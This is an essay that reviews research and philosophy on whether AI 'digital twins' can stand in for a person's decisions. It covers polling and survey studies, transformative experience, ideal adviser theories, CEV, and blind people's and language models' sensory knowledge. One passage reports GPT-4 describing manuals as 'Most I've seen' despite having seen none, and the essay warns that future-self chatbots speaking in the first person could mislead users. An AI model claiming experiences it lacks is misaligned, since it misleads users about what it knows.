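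Polling shows a similar pattern. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns report that their twins came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump but missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Verasight, which published the report, sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in twins falling short. Park and two of his co-authors have the opposite interest because they founded Simile, which develops simulations of human behaviour, although they did so after designing their study and collecting its data.

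Park's team also repeated some of Peng's tests on their own data. Twins given only demographics failed as Peng would predict, matching a model with no personal information 75% of the time and the real person 61% of the time. Twins given interviews and surveys matched the person more often (73%) than the uninformed model (64%). They also agreed with the person slightly more often than with a demographic stereotype. So insufficient individuation and stereotyping appear when the model has little information relevant to the question, and are not inherent to twins. This can happen even when the model has 500 of the person's answers.

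This matters for Ana, whose system has her messages but no interview. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave models people's Facebook posts and had them fill in a personality questionnaire as those people. The posts did not consistently help, more posts did not reliably reduce the error, and the models did worst for people with very high or very low scores. The study tested older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, and current ones may get more out of the same text. Even so, Ana's system might learn more from asking her about her life for half an hour than from twenty years of everyday messages.

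### From answers to values

If a twin captured Ana's values, what it learned about her views on one subject should help it predict her views on another. Li, Mo and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing this in *HugAgent*. They interviewed 54 people about healthcare, surveillance cameras and housing rules, and asked how their views would change in new circumstances, for example if cameras kept their footage for only two days. Models then had to infer each person's present views and predict the changes.

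Given a person's interview on the same subject, GPT-4o inferred their current views with 74.7% accuracy and predicted their changed views with 63.1% accuracy. Only 13 people were retested, and they scored about 85% on both tasks. When GPT-4o was given the same person's interview on a different subject, its accuracy fell to 58.6% and 44.6%. Adding more of the same-subject interview helped a little with current views and hardly at all with changed ones. Li and colleagues conclude that the models were matching associations within a topic and had not captured the person's own way of reasoning.

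That conclusion may be too strong. Someone can care about privacy when asked about cameras and about affordable rents when asked about housing, in which case her interview on one topic does reveal little about her views on the other. GPT-4o is also an old model by now. But the result fits the pattern in the larger studies, where twins did well on questions close to what people had already said and worse on questions further away. The ventilator question is very far from anything Ana has said.

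People also don't always act on the values they state. Someone may sincerely tell an interviewer that generosity matters to her and still keep most of the money in the dictator game. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how those values affect their behaviour when money or reputation is at stake. This would explain why the same transcripts helped so much with survey answers and not at all with the games. In terms of the noisy-choice formula, an interview might show that Ana cares about both money and fairness but not how much of one she would give up for the other, which a stand-in selling her piano needs to know.

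A twin's hyper-rationality matters more when the person's behaviour was not a mistake. Ana would probably not object to a twin that knows how many countries there are in Africa, even if she does not. But in the economic games, the "rational" choice was the one that earned the most money, and a player who gives some away has not made an error. A twin that leans towards keeping the money misrepresents something the player may care about.

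Other cases are harder to classify. Zhang and Ma report on a vaccine problem that tests for *omission bias*, the tendency to prefer a larger harm from doing nothing to a smaller harm from acting. About 45% of people typically refuse the vaccine. In the five models for which they give figures, the twins refused 0.2% to 9.4% of the time. Psychologists count the refusals as a bias, but some people who refuse might say on reflection that they do not want to cause the harm themselves. For them, refusing would reflect a value, and their twins would overrule it almost every time. Predictors of patients' treatment preferences could go wrong in the same way.

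These scores all measure how closely a twin's answers match the person's. They don't measure whether the twin reached an answer for the person's reasons, or whether the person would endorse what it did. Answering one question at a time is also unlike negotiating, where an early error changes what happens next. Peng and colleagues mention negotiating, working and dating on someone's behalf among the attractions of twins, and companies already offer AI doubles for some of this work, but a good survey score is weak evidence that a twin would do any of it as the person would.

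### Whether missing experience explains the errors

The twins' lack of human experience may explain some of these results. They are bad at reproducing people's ignorance and how people are swayed and give money away, all of which depend partly on how it feels to be those people. Zhang and Ma note that human concepts are grounded in the senses and in social life, while a language model learns its concepts from patterns in text, so similar answers may come from quite different representations. One of their tests compared the words that people and models associate with a given word. People's associations better predicted independent ratings of how pleasant or exciting words are. But the three models in that test were small or old, and the test cannot show whether they did worse because they lack feeling or because they lack capacity or data.

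Several of the errors have more ordinary explanations. One is that the twins had too little useful information about each person. Peng and colleagues compared them with a conventional statistical program that could learn from other participants' real answers to the question it had to predict. Even with 650 participants to learn from, and the same 500 answers about each person that the twins had, the program's average correlation stayed below 0.29. The questionnaires may contain little that bears on the new questions, in which case a human reader would also struggle to predict the answers.

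Training can also make a digital twin less like the person it models. After a language model has learned to continue text, companies train it further to be knowledgeable and helpful. According to Kinzinger and Hartmann, a 2026 study by Binz and colleagues found that this later training makes models of several families behave less like people. A model trained to get facts right will be poor at reproducing Ana's wrong guesses, whether or not it feels anything.

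Fine-tuning provides some evidence against the idea that the twins fall short because they lack experience. The open-weight model in Park's study scored 69.0% on the General Social Survey before it was fine-tuned on other people's answers and 75.2% afterward. If it had no experiences before, there is no reason to think fine-tuning gave it any, so experience was not needed to correct those errors. Experience could still be needed to correct some of the errors that remain, particularly in the games, where the model was too self-interested before fine-tuning and too generous after it.

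A better test would be to have human readers predict the same answers from the same transcripts. Neither Park's nor Peng's main results include such a comparison for individuals. If people did no better than the twins, the problem would probably be the transcripts. If they did better, researchers could then compare readers who had experienced what a question was about, such as a serious illness, with readers who had not.

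## Whether a value can be known without the experience

A system may have to advise Ana's doctors about putting her on a ventilator, which neither she nor the system has experienced. If nobody can tell how good or bad an experience is before having it, the system cannot predict how good or bad a month on the ventilator would be for her, however well it predicts her other choices. But Ana could not predict this either, so it would be unclear what the system should be faithful to when acting for her.

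### What Mary lacks

In a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson, Mary is a colour scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. She has learned every scientific fact about light, eyes and brains from black-and-white books and television. When she leaves the room and sees something red, Jackson says, she learns what it is like to see red. Most philosophers agree that she gains something, but they disagree about what it is.

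When Mary sees red for the first time, she may learn a fact that no lesson could have taught her. David Lewis denied this and thought she gains the ability to imagine, remember and recognise red. Others think she gains acquaintance, meaning that she is directly aware of an experience she used to know only by description. *Renewed Acquaintance* defends the view that the experience itself is part of the judgement she makes about it.

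This disagreement often makes no difference when Mary is choosing for someone else. Suppose that while she is still in her room, she has to order a coat for a friend outside, who has told her to get a red one, the brighter the better. Mary cannot picture the coat, but she can compare measurements of the light that each coat reflects. There may be a fact about how red looks that she doesn't know, but she does know that her friend likes red, which is a different fact. She can choose well because her friend has seen red and can say what she thinks of it.

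It is harder for Mary to judge what seeing red would be worth to her friend if neither of them has seen it. Suppose the friend grew up in a similar room and asks Mary whether to leave. People usually answer such a question by imagining the experience and noticing how they react, which Mary can't do. Seeing red herself would help only so far, because it would show her how she reacts, not how her friend would. *Expecting the Unexpected* (Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa, 2015) gives an example in which Mary likes sugar better than salt and her guard likes salt better than sugar. They can know equally well what both tastes are like and still value them differently. So knowing what an experience is like isn't enough to know what it is worth to a particular person.

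### A missing number

Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, argues that nobody can rationally decide whether to have a first child by thinking about what it would be like to have one. She starts from the standard formula for choosing under uncertainty:

expected value of an option = sum over its outcomes of (probability × value)

A rational person works this out for each option, at least roughly, and picks the option with the highest total.

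Paul calls an experience *epistemically transformative* if people can learn what it is like only by having it, and *personally transformative* if it also changes them deeply, for example by replacing the things they care about most. She thinks having a child is usually both. A childless person is therefore in Mary's position. Before Mary leaves her room, she doesn't know whether red will delight or terrify her. Even if she knew it would frighten her, she wouldn't know how much. She has no value to put into the formula, and Paul compares her to someone who cannot say what winning a lottery would be worth because he doesn't know the prize.

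In Paul's view, approximation doesn't solve this, because a rough value is still a value and Mary has none. The rules that decision theorists offer for cases where the probabilities are unknown don't solve it either. One such rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but Mary would have to know how bad the worst outcomes are. If she guesses correctly, that is luck and doesn't make her choice rational.

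The argument applies only to the value of what an experience is like. Ana might refuse the ventilator because she doesn't want her sister to spend a year at her bedside, and she can judge that reason without knowing what being on it feels like. Paul accepts that people can choose for reasons like this, but warns that the experience could be so good or so bad that it outweighs everything else they considered.

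If Paul is right, Ana's belief that the ventilator would be unbearable has no rational basis, at least where it rests on what she imagines the ventilator would be like. A system that predicted this belief perfectly would only be predicting her guess. The system would then be in no worse a position than Ana to judge the value of the experience.

The argument may go too far. Dougherty and colleagues note that nearly every choice has some chance of leading to a new experience. If Mary accepts a first date, she may one day become a parent. If one missing value makes the calculation impossible, she cannot rationally accept or decline the date, and the formula is useless for almost every decision.

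### Asking people who have had it

Dougherty and colleagues argue that someone who doesn't know what an experience is like may still be able to estimate its value. They imagine a funfair with a Mystery Closet, where visitors have an experience so rare that almost none have had it before. Thousands have been in, and all of them say they greatly valued it. Entry is free. A visitor named Mary has no idea what happens in the closet, but she has excellent evidence that she would be glad to have gone in. The same goes for bad experiences. Someone who has never been tortured can still rationally turn down an offer of a few dollars to be tortured.

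Reports are usually mixed, and then they supply probabilities. Suppose Ana had been born without a sense of smell and a surgeon could give her one. Let 0 stand for her life as it is. Of the people who have had the operation, 60% say it enriched their lives, which we can score as +10, and 40% say it made the world slightly disgusting, which we can score as −5. The expected value is

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−5) = 6 − 2 = +4

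so the operation looks worth having, unless Ana is especially averse to risk. In fact it beats staying as she is whenever the chance of the good outcome is above one in three. She, or a stand-in, can work this out without knowing what anything smells like.

People also learn about value by watching. Dougherty and colleagues describe a dog racing along a beach after a ball, plainly happy, although no human knows what it is like to be a dog. People can also reason from similar experiences. Lewis said he would never know what Vegemite tastes like unless he tried it. Without tasting it, Mary can still read that it is intensely salty and savoury, and if anchovies and soy sauce have always revolted her, she can infer that she probably won't like it.

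A stand-in can use all these methods without having had any of the experiences. To predict whether Ana would like Vegemite, it needs to know how she has reacted to anchovies. Its own reaction, if it has any, would be weaker evidence.

### What Paul says in reply

Paul argues against relying on testimony, starting from Lewis's point that no description can teach you what Vegemite tastes like. Dougherty and colleagues accept this point but think it is irrelevant, because the witnesses they have in mind report how much they valued the experience, not how it felt.

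A better reply is that the numbers may be wrong. Paul considers someone who lists the outcomes as "Vegemite tastes delicious" and "Vegemite tastes disgusting". She says these labels do not determine any values, because one needs experience to know how intense the delight or disgust would be. If the lives of the patients who were unhappy after the operation were really worth −20, the total would be 6 − 8 = −2, and Ana should refuse.

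This is a serious worry, but besides labeling the experience, witnesses can compare it with things Ana knows. If the unhappy patients say that the smells bother them less than their arthritis does, and Ana has arthritis too, she learns something about how bad the outcome is without learning how it feels. An imprecise comparison may be enough, because with these probabilities the operation is the better choice unless the bad outcome is worse than −15.

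Paul also objects that choosing by statistics means ignoring one's own preferences. She imagines Sally, who has always thought a child would make her happy but decides against having one because the figures show that childless people do better. Anne has always expected to be miserable as a mother but has a child because, in her case, the figures show that parents do better. Paul finds both of them bizarre, but Dougherty and colleagues disagree. They think Anne has changed her mind about what would satisfy her preferences after seeing new evidence. It would be odd for Anne to disregard whether she will be happy, but she is using the figures to find out.

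They seem right about this, but only if the figures apply to Anne. In correspondence with them, Paul accepted that people can rely on testimony in simple cases like the Mystery Closet, but said that in many transformative cases people value the same experience very differently. An average can then mislead. Suppose 60% of the surgeon's patients were glad of the operation, as before, but the rate was 90% among the half who had always sought out new sensations and 30% among the rest. The expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = +8.5 for the first group and 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 5 = −0.5 for the second. Anne leaves parties early and orders the same lunch every week, which suggests she belongs to the second group and should probably keep her life as it is.

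Dougherty and colleagues reply that this is a different kind of ignorance. Ana doesn't know *which* experience she would have, a pleasant one or an unpleasant one, and decision theory is meant for that kind of uncertainty. People face it with familiar outcomes too, as when they don't know whether they will walk home in the rain. Sparse or conflicting evidence makes it worse, but better evidence about Ana would reduce it. Paul suspected in 2015 that more research would help only to a limited extent, because placing oneself in the right group takes self-knowledge that people can't have in advance. But a stand-in may have an advantage here, since twenty years of messages could be a better guide to how Ana has taken to new things than her own impression of herself.

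The hardest problem for testimony is that the experience may have changed the witnesses. Paul (2014), in *Transformative Experience*, imagines a one-time chance to become a vampire. All your friends and relatives have already done it and tell you it is the best thing ever, but they now judge by a vampire's tastes. Elizabeth Harman's *Transformative experiences and reliance on moral testimony* (2015) discusses parenthood, a more ordinary case. Parents may report that their lives are better because they are glad their children exist, and it can be reasonable to be glad of that even if their lives are worse. Harman concludes that it is still generally reasonable to rely on what people say about the value of their lives. For the ventilator, though, testimony cannot settle whether to follow Ana's present values or the ones she might acquire after a year in intensive care, so someone has to decide.

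Paul makes two concessions that matter more for machines than for parents. Jackson's Mary has all of science, so she might know which feelings red would cause in her. Paul's version of Mary lacks this knowledge because no ordinary human has it. Paul also says that if a perfect physical duplicate of you had a child and then told you what values to assign, you could use the formula. She sets this aside as science fiction. But in both cases, the missing value becomes available to someone who still hasn't had the experience. So the usual obstacle is not knowing how this particular person would react. Having the experience removes that obstacle, but good enough evidence from elsewhere would too. The duplicate did have the child, though, and testimony about value has to begin with someone who had the experience, even if the stand-in who uses it did not.

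### What a better-informed Ana would want

If Ana's opinion of the ventilator is partly a guess, a stand-in could aim at what she would want if she knew more. This may conflict with substituted judgement, because her actual decision would have reflected her ignorance. But the approach has a long history in the philosophy of well-being, where *full-information accounts* define what is good for a person by what she would want if she were fully informed.

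Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well Being, and Reasonable Desires*, traces how philosophers arrived at the idea that what is good for me is what a fully informed version of me would desire. The simplest proposal is that something is good for me if I desire it, but I may desire a drug without knowing what it will do to me in ten years. So perhaps it is good for me if I would desire it knowing all the facts. I may also need to understand those facts, and to choose well between two films I would need to know how each would affect me. A fully informed self must then have experienced all the lives open to me, but those experiences would make it a very different person. If I am a labourer with little schooling and this self has discovered the joy of proving theorems, its wish to spend the evening on mathematics has little to do with what is good for me.

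Peter Railton's solution was to ask what the informed self would want the *actual* self to want. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* gives the example of a trip to the cinema. A fully informed person doesn't want to look up the film's start time, because she already knows it, but she would advise her uninformed self to look it up. Philosophers therefore call her an *ideal adviser*.

An ideal adviser for Ana would share her concerns and know what it is like for her both to be on the ventilator and to refuse it. This adviser would be the perfect stand-in, but two philosophers argued in the mid-1990s that no such adviser could exist.

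### Three ways to learn about a life

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, called the approach unworkable. He argued this by considering the ways an adviser might come to know the lives she has to compare.

A person could use reports to learn about lives she hasn't led. Sobel thinks this would fail for some lives, because they contain things that she can appreciate only by living them. Paul makes the same point about tasting Vegemite.

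An adviser who lived each of a person's possible lives in turn would go through the same events as that person without having the same experiences, because she would remember the earlier lives. *Phenomenal Well-Being* (Campbell, 2006) gives the example of someone whose possible lives all include 1963. The news of President Kennedy's assassination shocks her in the first life, but in the second she has been expecting it. Similarly, a life of odd jobs would feel different to someone who remembered a long, happy career as a doctor than to someone with no such memory.

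The adviser might therefore forget each life before starting the next, then recover all her memories at the end and compare the lives. Sobel considers this the most plausible version, but sees two problems. The first is that suddenly remembering a life from a very different outlook may be quite unlike living it. An adviser who has just recalled forty years of prayer in a convent, along with thirty other lives, looks back on those years with attitudes the nun never had, so she might misjudge how good they were. The second is that recalling so many lives might drive her mad. One could stipulate that she stays sane, but perhaps anyone who could stay sane would be too different from Ana to be a guide to what is good for her.

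Sobel has two further objections, which do not depend on how the adviser learns. First, people's outlooks change with age, so Ana at twenty and Ana at seventy would have different ideal advisers, who may disagree. Second, an adviser who has known a nearly perfect life may conclude that the real Ana would be better off dead. The adviser would be judging by how far she had fallen rather than by how good the remaining life was, as people might after an accident that badly damaged their minds. An adviser with vivid memories of Ana at the piano could easily undervalue life on the ventilator, in a wheelchair with a tube in her throat.

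### Who does the comparing?

Norlin (1995), reviewing a paper Connie Rosati published that year, distinguishes two of Rosati's criticisms. One is that Ana may not care what her adviser wants, because the adviser may need emotional capacities that Ana lacks to understand every option fully. Someone who freely points out her friends' faults would need empathy to grasp how this hurts them. But if she has no empathy, she may not care what an empathetic version of herself wants, just as someone who hates chocolate need not order chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving self recommends it.

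The other criticism is that no single person could compare the lives. Choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream is easy because eating either one leaves your tastes as they were. But Rosati compares a life of sympathetic attention to others with a life of resolute insensitivity to them, and to appreciate either one fully, you have to be a certain sort of person already. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to change character so completely between them that she would have no personality of her own left to prefer one.

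Norlin doubts that this proves an ideal adviser impossible, since Rosati shows only that such a person is very hard to imagine. He also notes that her arguments apply only if "fully informed" means knowing everything about the options. If it means knowing everything that *Ana* is capable of knowing, Rosati might accept the account. Rosati has a related worry, that people's ideals about what sort of person to be can conflict with their present motives. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu (1997) answers this by counting those ideals among their motives.

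Shemmer adds a difficulty that would remain even if the adviser were possible. Suppose the adviser has tasted hundreds of wines and now loves expensive ones. She shouldn't recommend them to Ana, who couldn't taste the difference. But to know which of her own desires to set aside, she needs a standard for what suits Ana, and having had more experiences doesn't provide one. Requiring her to be benevolent would be circular, because benevolence means promoting Ana's well-being, which is what the account was supposed to define. A nurse who has been on a ventilator faces the same problem on a smaller scale.

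### Rough comparison may be enough

Campbell defends the version with forgetting by lowering the standard. He has the adviser compare lives two at a time, repeating them as often as she likes. A life gets two points for each win, one for each tie and none for each loss. Suppose she finds X about equal to Y, and Y about equal to Z, but is sure X is better than Z. X then scores 3, Y 2 and Z 1, which gives her a sensible ranking even though she couldn't separate X from Y or Y from Z directly. The order may be imprecise, but Campbell argues that it would be far more reliable than the comparisons people already trust themselves to make.

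He concedes to Rosati that nobody can fully appreciate a sadist's life and a philanthropist's at the same time. But people know whether they prefer chocolate or strawberry, even though they can't fully taste both at once either.

This works partly because Campbell has changed the question. His adviser reports only how satisfying each life felt to the person living it, not which life she would want for Ana, and he thinks any competent adviser would report much the same. He admits that the most satisfying life open to someone might be that of a serial killer, which she would not want for herself. Ana also cares about things she will never feel. If someone plays her piano after she has sold it, the music adds nothing to her satisfaction unless she hears about it. Campbell's method would therefore suit questions about pain and comfort on a ventilator better than questions about what Ana's life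 should stand for.

Another reply is that the adviser does not have to live the lives at all. In a 2006 doctoral thesis, Anton Tupa argued that she could assess a life accurately without taking up its point of view, and saw no important sense in which knowing what something is like is evaluative. That is probably too strong, since someone who learns what severe pain is like surely learns something about why it is bad, though she could have learned it another way. Dougherty and colleagues make the more modest claim that having an experience is only one of several ways to learn its value, and that claim is enough for a stand-in.

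Sobel himself later defended informed desires against a different criticism. David Enoch had asked why anyone who thinks that desires *make* things good should prefer informed desires to actual ones. He argued that informing people's desires makes sense only if what is good for them doesn't depend on those desires, just as charging a watch's battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) answers that information gives people a more accurate understanding of what they are choosing. Someone who would love pineapple but has never tried it has no desire for it now, yet would benefit from eating it.

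A person's experience can determine what is good for them even if a stand-in doesn't share it. Pineapple may be good for Ana only because she would like it after tasting it, but a stand-in can predict her reaction without tasting pineapple, and no ideal adviser has to exist. The stand-in can be right because it knows that she loves mangoes. Sobel's and Rosati's objections damage a definition of well-being, which has to give the right answer for every pair of lives, but predictions about individual decisions can be useful even if they are sometimes wrong.

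### An AI that works out what people would want

*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* draws a similar distinction when it applies these objections to artificial intelligence. CEV, or *coherent extrapolated volition*, is Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that a powerful AI should be guided by what humanity would want if, for example, it knew more and had more time to think. Extrapolating humanity's preferences in this way might require extrapolating each person's first, which looks much like consulting that person's ideal adviser. But the proposal is a way of *estimating* what is good for that person, so it can tolerate some error.

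The article suggests simulating many versions of a person, each developing along a different path, and letting some of them vote and trade in a kind of parliament. This idea, adapted from Nick Bostrom, gives versions that disagree a way to reach a decision. It also avoids Sobel's problems with amnesia, since no version has to live more than one life. But each member lacks experience of the other lives, and may over- or undervalue parts of its own. The parliament might still decide that the actual person is better off dead.

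Yudkowsky replied in the comments that an AI shouldn't treat every desire a person might acquire as a reason to act. If he became addicted to heroin, he would badly want more of it, but he didn't want that to count in favour of giving him any. He preferred that the AI use his current values to judge his possible future experiences. He also wanted its model of those experiences to be abstract, because a fully detailed simulation might create a person who really goes through them. But then the AI has to weigh conscious experiences without being conscious itself, and he said he had no good idea how to solve that problem. He compared the problem to modelling things getting wet without modelling any water.

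The difficulty is less severe for a stand-in like Ana's, which can draw on reports from people who have had the experiences. It would be severe for an AI planning kinds of life that nobody has lived.

### Whether the requirement excludes humans too

An obvious objection to the view that a stand-in must have had an experience to know its value is that it rules out too many people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* notes that many people have to decide, for themselves or for others, about surgery that would provide a new sense. A hearing mother who decides for her deaf baby has not experienced being deaf from birth. If she therefore cannot judge the value of that life, she should not make the decision, and it is hard to say who should.

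The strength of the objection depends on what the stand-in must share. If the stand-in must have experienced being on the ventilator from Ana's point of view, even Ana doesn't qualify. Nobody could meet that requirement, so failing to meet it isn't a fault specific to machines.

Requiring the stand-in to have had the same *kind* of experience would admit a stranger who once spent a week on a ventilator but exclude Ana's sister. What counts as the same kind is also unclear. Someone who spent that week heavily sedated may know little about a year awake, and a patient who expected to recover may know little about what it is like for one who doesn't. The more closely the experience has to match, the fewer people qualify, until we are back to requiring Ana's own point of view.

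A defender could say that sharing an experience is a matter of degree. Nobody matches Ana perfectly, but her sister has been frightened, short of breath and dependent on others, so she comes much closer than a machine that has never felt anything. This is a fair answer, and it allows human stand-ins to qualify. But it turns the requirement into a claim about evidence. Experience makes someone more likely to judge correctly, and other things may do so too, such as a thousand former patients' accounts and a long record of Ana's reactions. We would then have to compare how well people and systems judge. Blind people's knowledge of colour gives some idea of how much people can learn from others about experiences they have not had.

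The remaining requirement is that a stand-in should have had *some* experience, which every human meets and an unfeeling machine would not. Mary's story doesn't support this requirement, because she has had plenty of experiences, just not that of seeing red. But her other experiences do help her understand what people tell her about red. If someone says it is frightening, she knows what fear is like. A system that has never felt anything has no such starting point, so when a patient says that the ventilator was worse than a broken hip, it cannot compare either with suffering of its own.

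The system can, however, use Ana's experience. If she has described her broken hip and what she would have given to avoid it, the system can estimate how bad being on a ventilator would be for her by comparison, and put a rough number into the formula. It may get the number right without grasping why either experience is bad, while a human who has also broken a hip can easily get it wrong by relying too much on her own experience.

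### Advice from a simulated future self

Some people already consult something that looks like an ideal adviser. In the *Science News* column *Struggling with a hard life choice?*, Gupta (2026) describes chatbots that play an older version of the user and says that talking to one can help people paralysed by a hard decision. A childless woman of thirty could ask a chatbot playing her at sixty whether she is glad she had children.

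The chatbot resembles Paul's perfect duplicate, except that the duplicate had the child and came back with the values. The chatbot can only combine what it knows about the user with what it has learned from other people. Its answer could still be useful, as the surgeon's figures were to Ana, and it could be better than an average if the chatbot has good evidence about how she differs from other patients. Gupta writes in the column that the question is what information to feed the bots.

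But the first-person voice could mislead. "I've never regretted it" sounds like a memory, and a user may trust it more than a statement that 60% of people like her don't regret it. A single chatbot also gives only one answer, while Sobel would expect many future selves who disagree. A more honest design might let the user talk to ten future selves, six who are glad and four who aren't, so that she also learns the odds.

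## Evidence on judging experiences one has not had

If experience is only one source of evidence about what months on a ventilator would be like for Ana, researchers can test how much it adds. Ideally, they would compare decisions like hers made by stand-ins who have been on a ventilator with those made by stand-ins who haven't. Psychologists have instead compared blind people with sighted people, mothers with childless women, and patients with healthy people.

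The studies measure three different things. *Accuracy* is whether someone correctly judges what an experience is like or how another person feels about it. *Concern* is how much they care about that person. *Feeling understood* is whether that person believes she is understood, correctly or not. A nurse who once spent a week on a ventilator might care about Ana more than a stranger would and make her feel understood, yet still be wrong about what she dreads.

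The people in these studies have all had experiences of some kind, so comparing them can only show what difference it makes to have had the *same kind* of experience. Only the tests of language models give direct evidence about a stand-in that may have had no experiences at all.

### What people born blind know about appearance

Research shows that blind people know much more about colour than John Locke suggested. He argued that a man born blind could learn to call marigolds yellow and still think the word described how they feel to the touch. Blind adults know that red is similar to orange and unlike blue. The National Eye Institute (2021) describes research at Johns Hopkins University in which people born blind understood why two bananas are probably the same colour.

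Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, looked for the limits of such knowledge. They asked 20 people blind from birth and 20 sighted people to sort the names of 30 animals into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. They calculated how well each person's piles correlated with those of the sighted group. They also scored how easily sighted people could put each feature into words, giving higher scores when people used few words and agreed on them.

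| Feature | Ease of description | Sighted person with sighted group | Blind person with sighted group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.11 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Texture | 0.17 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Colour | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.12 |

The difference between blind and sighted people was small enough to be due to chance for shape, but very large for colour. Sighted people put polar bears, sheep and swans together because they are white, while the blind participants' piles showed no such groups.

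Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that an ostrich is a bird can work out that it has feathers and wings, but not its colour. If blind people learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on colour, which is the easiest feature to describe.

These inferences led to some characteristic errors. Half the blind participants said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. When asked whether a wolf, a gorilla or a bear had the most unusual shape, 63% of blind participants chose the gorilla, while 70% of sighted participants chose the wolf. But inference was sometimes more accurate than sight. Most blind participants correctly said that sharks have scales, which are too fine to see easily, while most sighted participants said that sharks have skin.

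*Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, 2025) describes a later study in which 19 people born blind were asked how many colours various objects would have. Their guesses had an average correlation of 0.59 with those of a sighted group, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people. The blind participants often reasoned from an object's purpose, for example that a book of fairy tales would have many colours because it has to catch a child's attention.

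People can know a fact without using it. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes a study by Connolly and colleagues in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruit and vegetables but did not use colour when sorting them into groups. A stand-in could likewise answer questions about the noise of an intensive care ward correctly but forget to consider noise when advising Ana. The flag patent case was similar, in that Moseley-Braun's experience made her notice the problem. Ignoring appearance isn't always a fault, though. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* notes that experts on living things also rely less on looks and more on behaviour and ecology.

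Language may even convey associations that nobody would think to teach. Sighted people tend to judge red as heavier than yellow. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people blind from an early age have the same tendency, but a weaker one.

These studies measured accuracy, or at least agreement with sighted people, and did not measure concern or whether anyone felt understood. They are good evidence against Locke, because they show that people who lack an experience can know a lot about it and reason well with that knowledge. They do not show that a stand-in with no experiences could do the same. Blind people can touch and hear, and they have felt pleasure and pain, so they can compare what others tell them with many experiences of their own. Knowing a swan's colour is also different from knowing how much someone would mind never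 seeing a swan again.

### What language models know about the senses

A language model trained only on text cannot touch or hear. In an early test, *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (Marjieh, Griffiths and colleagues, 2023), GPT models rated the similarity of pairs of colours, tastes, consonants, and sounds that differed in pitch, loudness or timbre. The models' ratings correlated with people's in all six modalities. For colours, which the models received as codes, the ratings reproduced the colour wheel, which runs from red through orange, yellow, green and blue back to red. The researchers see the results as a minimum estimate of how much information about perception language contains.

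Models do less well at judging how the senses and the body contribute to a concept. Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Nature Human Behaviour*, compared models' and people's ratings of thousands of words. The models' ratings were closest to people's on abstract features, such as how pleasant something is, further off on sensory features, and furthest off on motor features, such as which parts of the body people use to interact with something. Models also trained on images were closer to people on visual features. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, regard the study as a way of distinguishing what people learn through language from what they learn through their senses and movements.

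In a similar test, four GPT models rated how strongly people perceive various things through each sense. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) reports that the larger models' ratings were closer to human ratings. But even the best model differed from people more than people differed from one another.

More data can correct some of these errors. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* reports that Wu and colleagues fine-tuned models on some of the human ratings and substantially improved the models' other ratings. The models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about the limits of current models.

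Hauptman and colleagues gave their task about colourful objects to a text-only version of GPT-4. Its guesses had an average correlation of 0.5 with those of both blind and sighted people, so it did somewhat worse than the blind participants. When asked about the colours of instruction manuals, it began its explanation with "Most I've seen", although it had never seen one. Like the chatbots that play a user's future self, a stand-in that talked this way about breathlessness could make Ana feel understood without being any more accurate.

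If these models have no experiences, their successes show that a system can make many accurate sensory judgements without any, though it still depends on people who had the experiences and wrote about them. The failures are harder to interpret because the models lack data as well as senses, and fine-tuning reduced the errors by adding only data. All of these tests measure accuracy, and most cover judgements about people in general, whereas Ana's stand-in has to judge how bad an experience would be for her.

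### Whether it helps to have been through the same thing

A 2010 study by Hodges and colleagues is unusual in measuring viewers' concern for the people they watched, how well understood those people felt, and how accurately viewers inferred their thoughts and feelings. Twenty new mothers described their experience on video, and 60 other women watched the videos: 20 had never had a child, 20 were pregnant for the first time and 20 had just had their first baby. Women whose experience was closer to the mothers' expressed more concern for them, and the mothers felt better understood by these women after seeing their responses. But these women were no more accurate about what the mothers had been thinking and feeling. Viewers who were new mothers tended to project their own experiences onto the women in the videos.

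Having had a baby helped viewers care about the mothers and helped the mothers feel understood, but it apparently did not help viewers understand them. Israelashvili, Sauter and Fischer (2020), in *Different faces of empathy*, criticise the study for its small sample and for not deciding in advance how to measure accuracy. With 20 women in each group, the study was likely to detect only a large difference in accuracy.

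Israelashvili and colleagues expected people to judge another person's emotions more accurately if they had had a similar experience, and tested this in four studies with 803 people. Participants watched videos of people describing upsetting events, such as a fight with a parent or signs that a partner was cheating. They then rated how strongly each speaker had felt several emotions, and the researchers compared these ratings with the speaker's own. In all four studies, participants who were more familiar with the kind of event were less accurate. The fourth study suggested that this was partly because watching the video upset them more.

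This doesn't prove that having an experience makes people worse judges of it. The researchers didn't randomly assign experiences such as being cheated on by a partner, so people who had been through them may have differed in other ways too. In the first study, participants could also report being familiar with an event because it had happened to someone they knew. The speakers rated their own emotions about a year after recording the videos and may have misremembered how they felt. Still, if similar experience made people much more accurate, four studies should have shown some sign of it.

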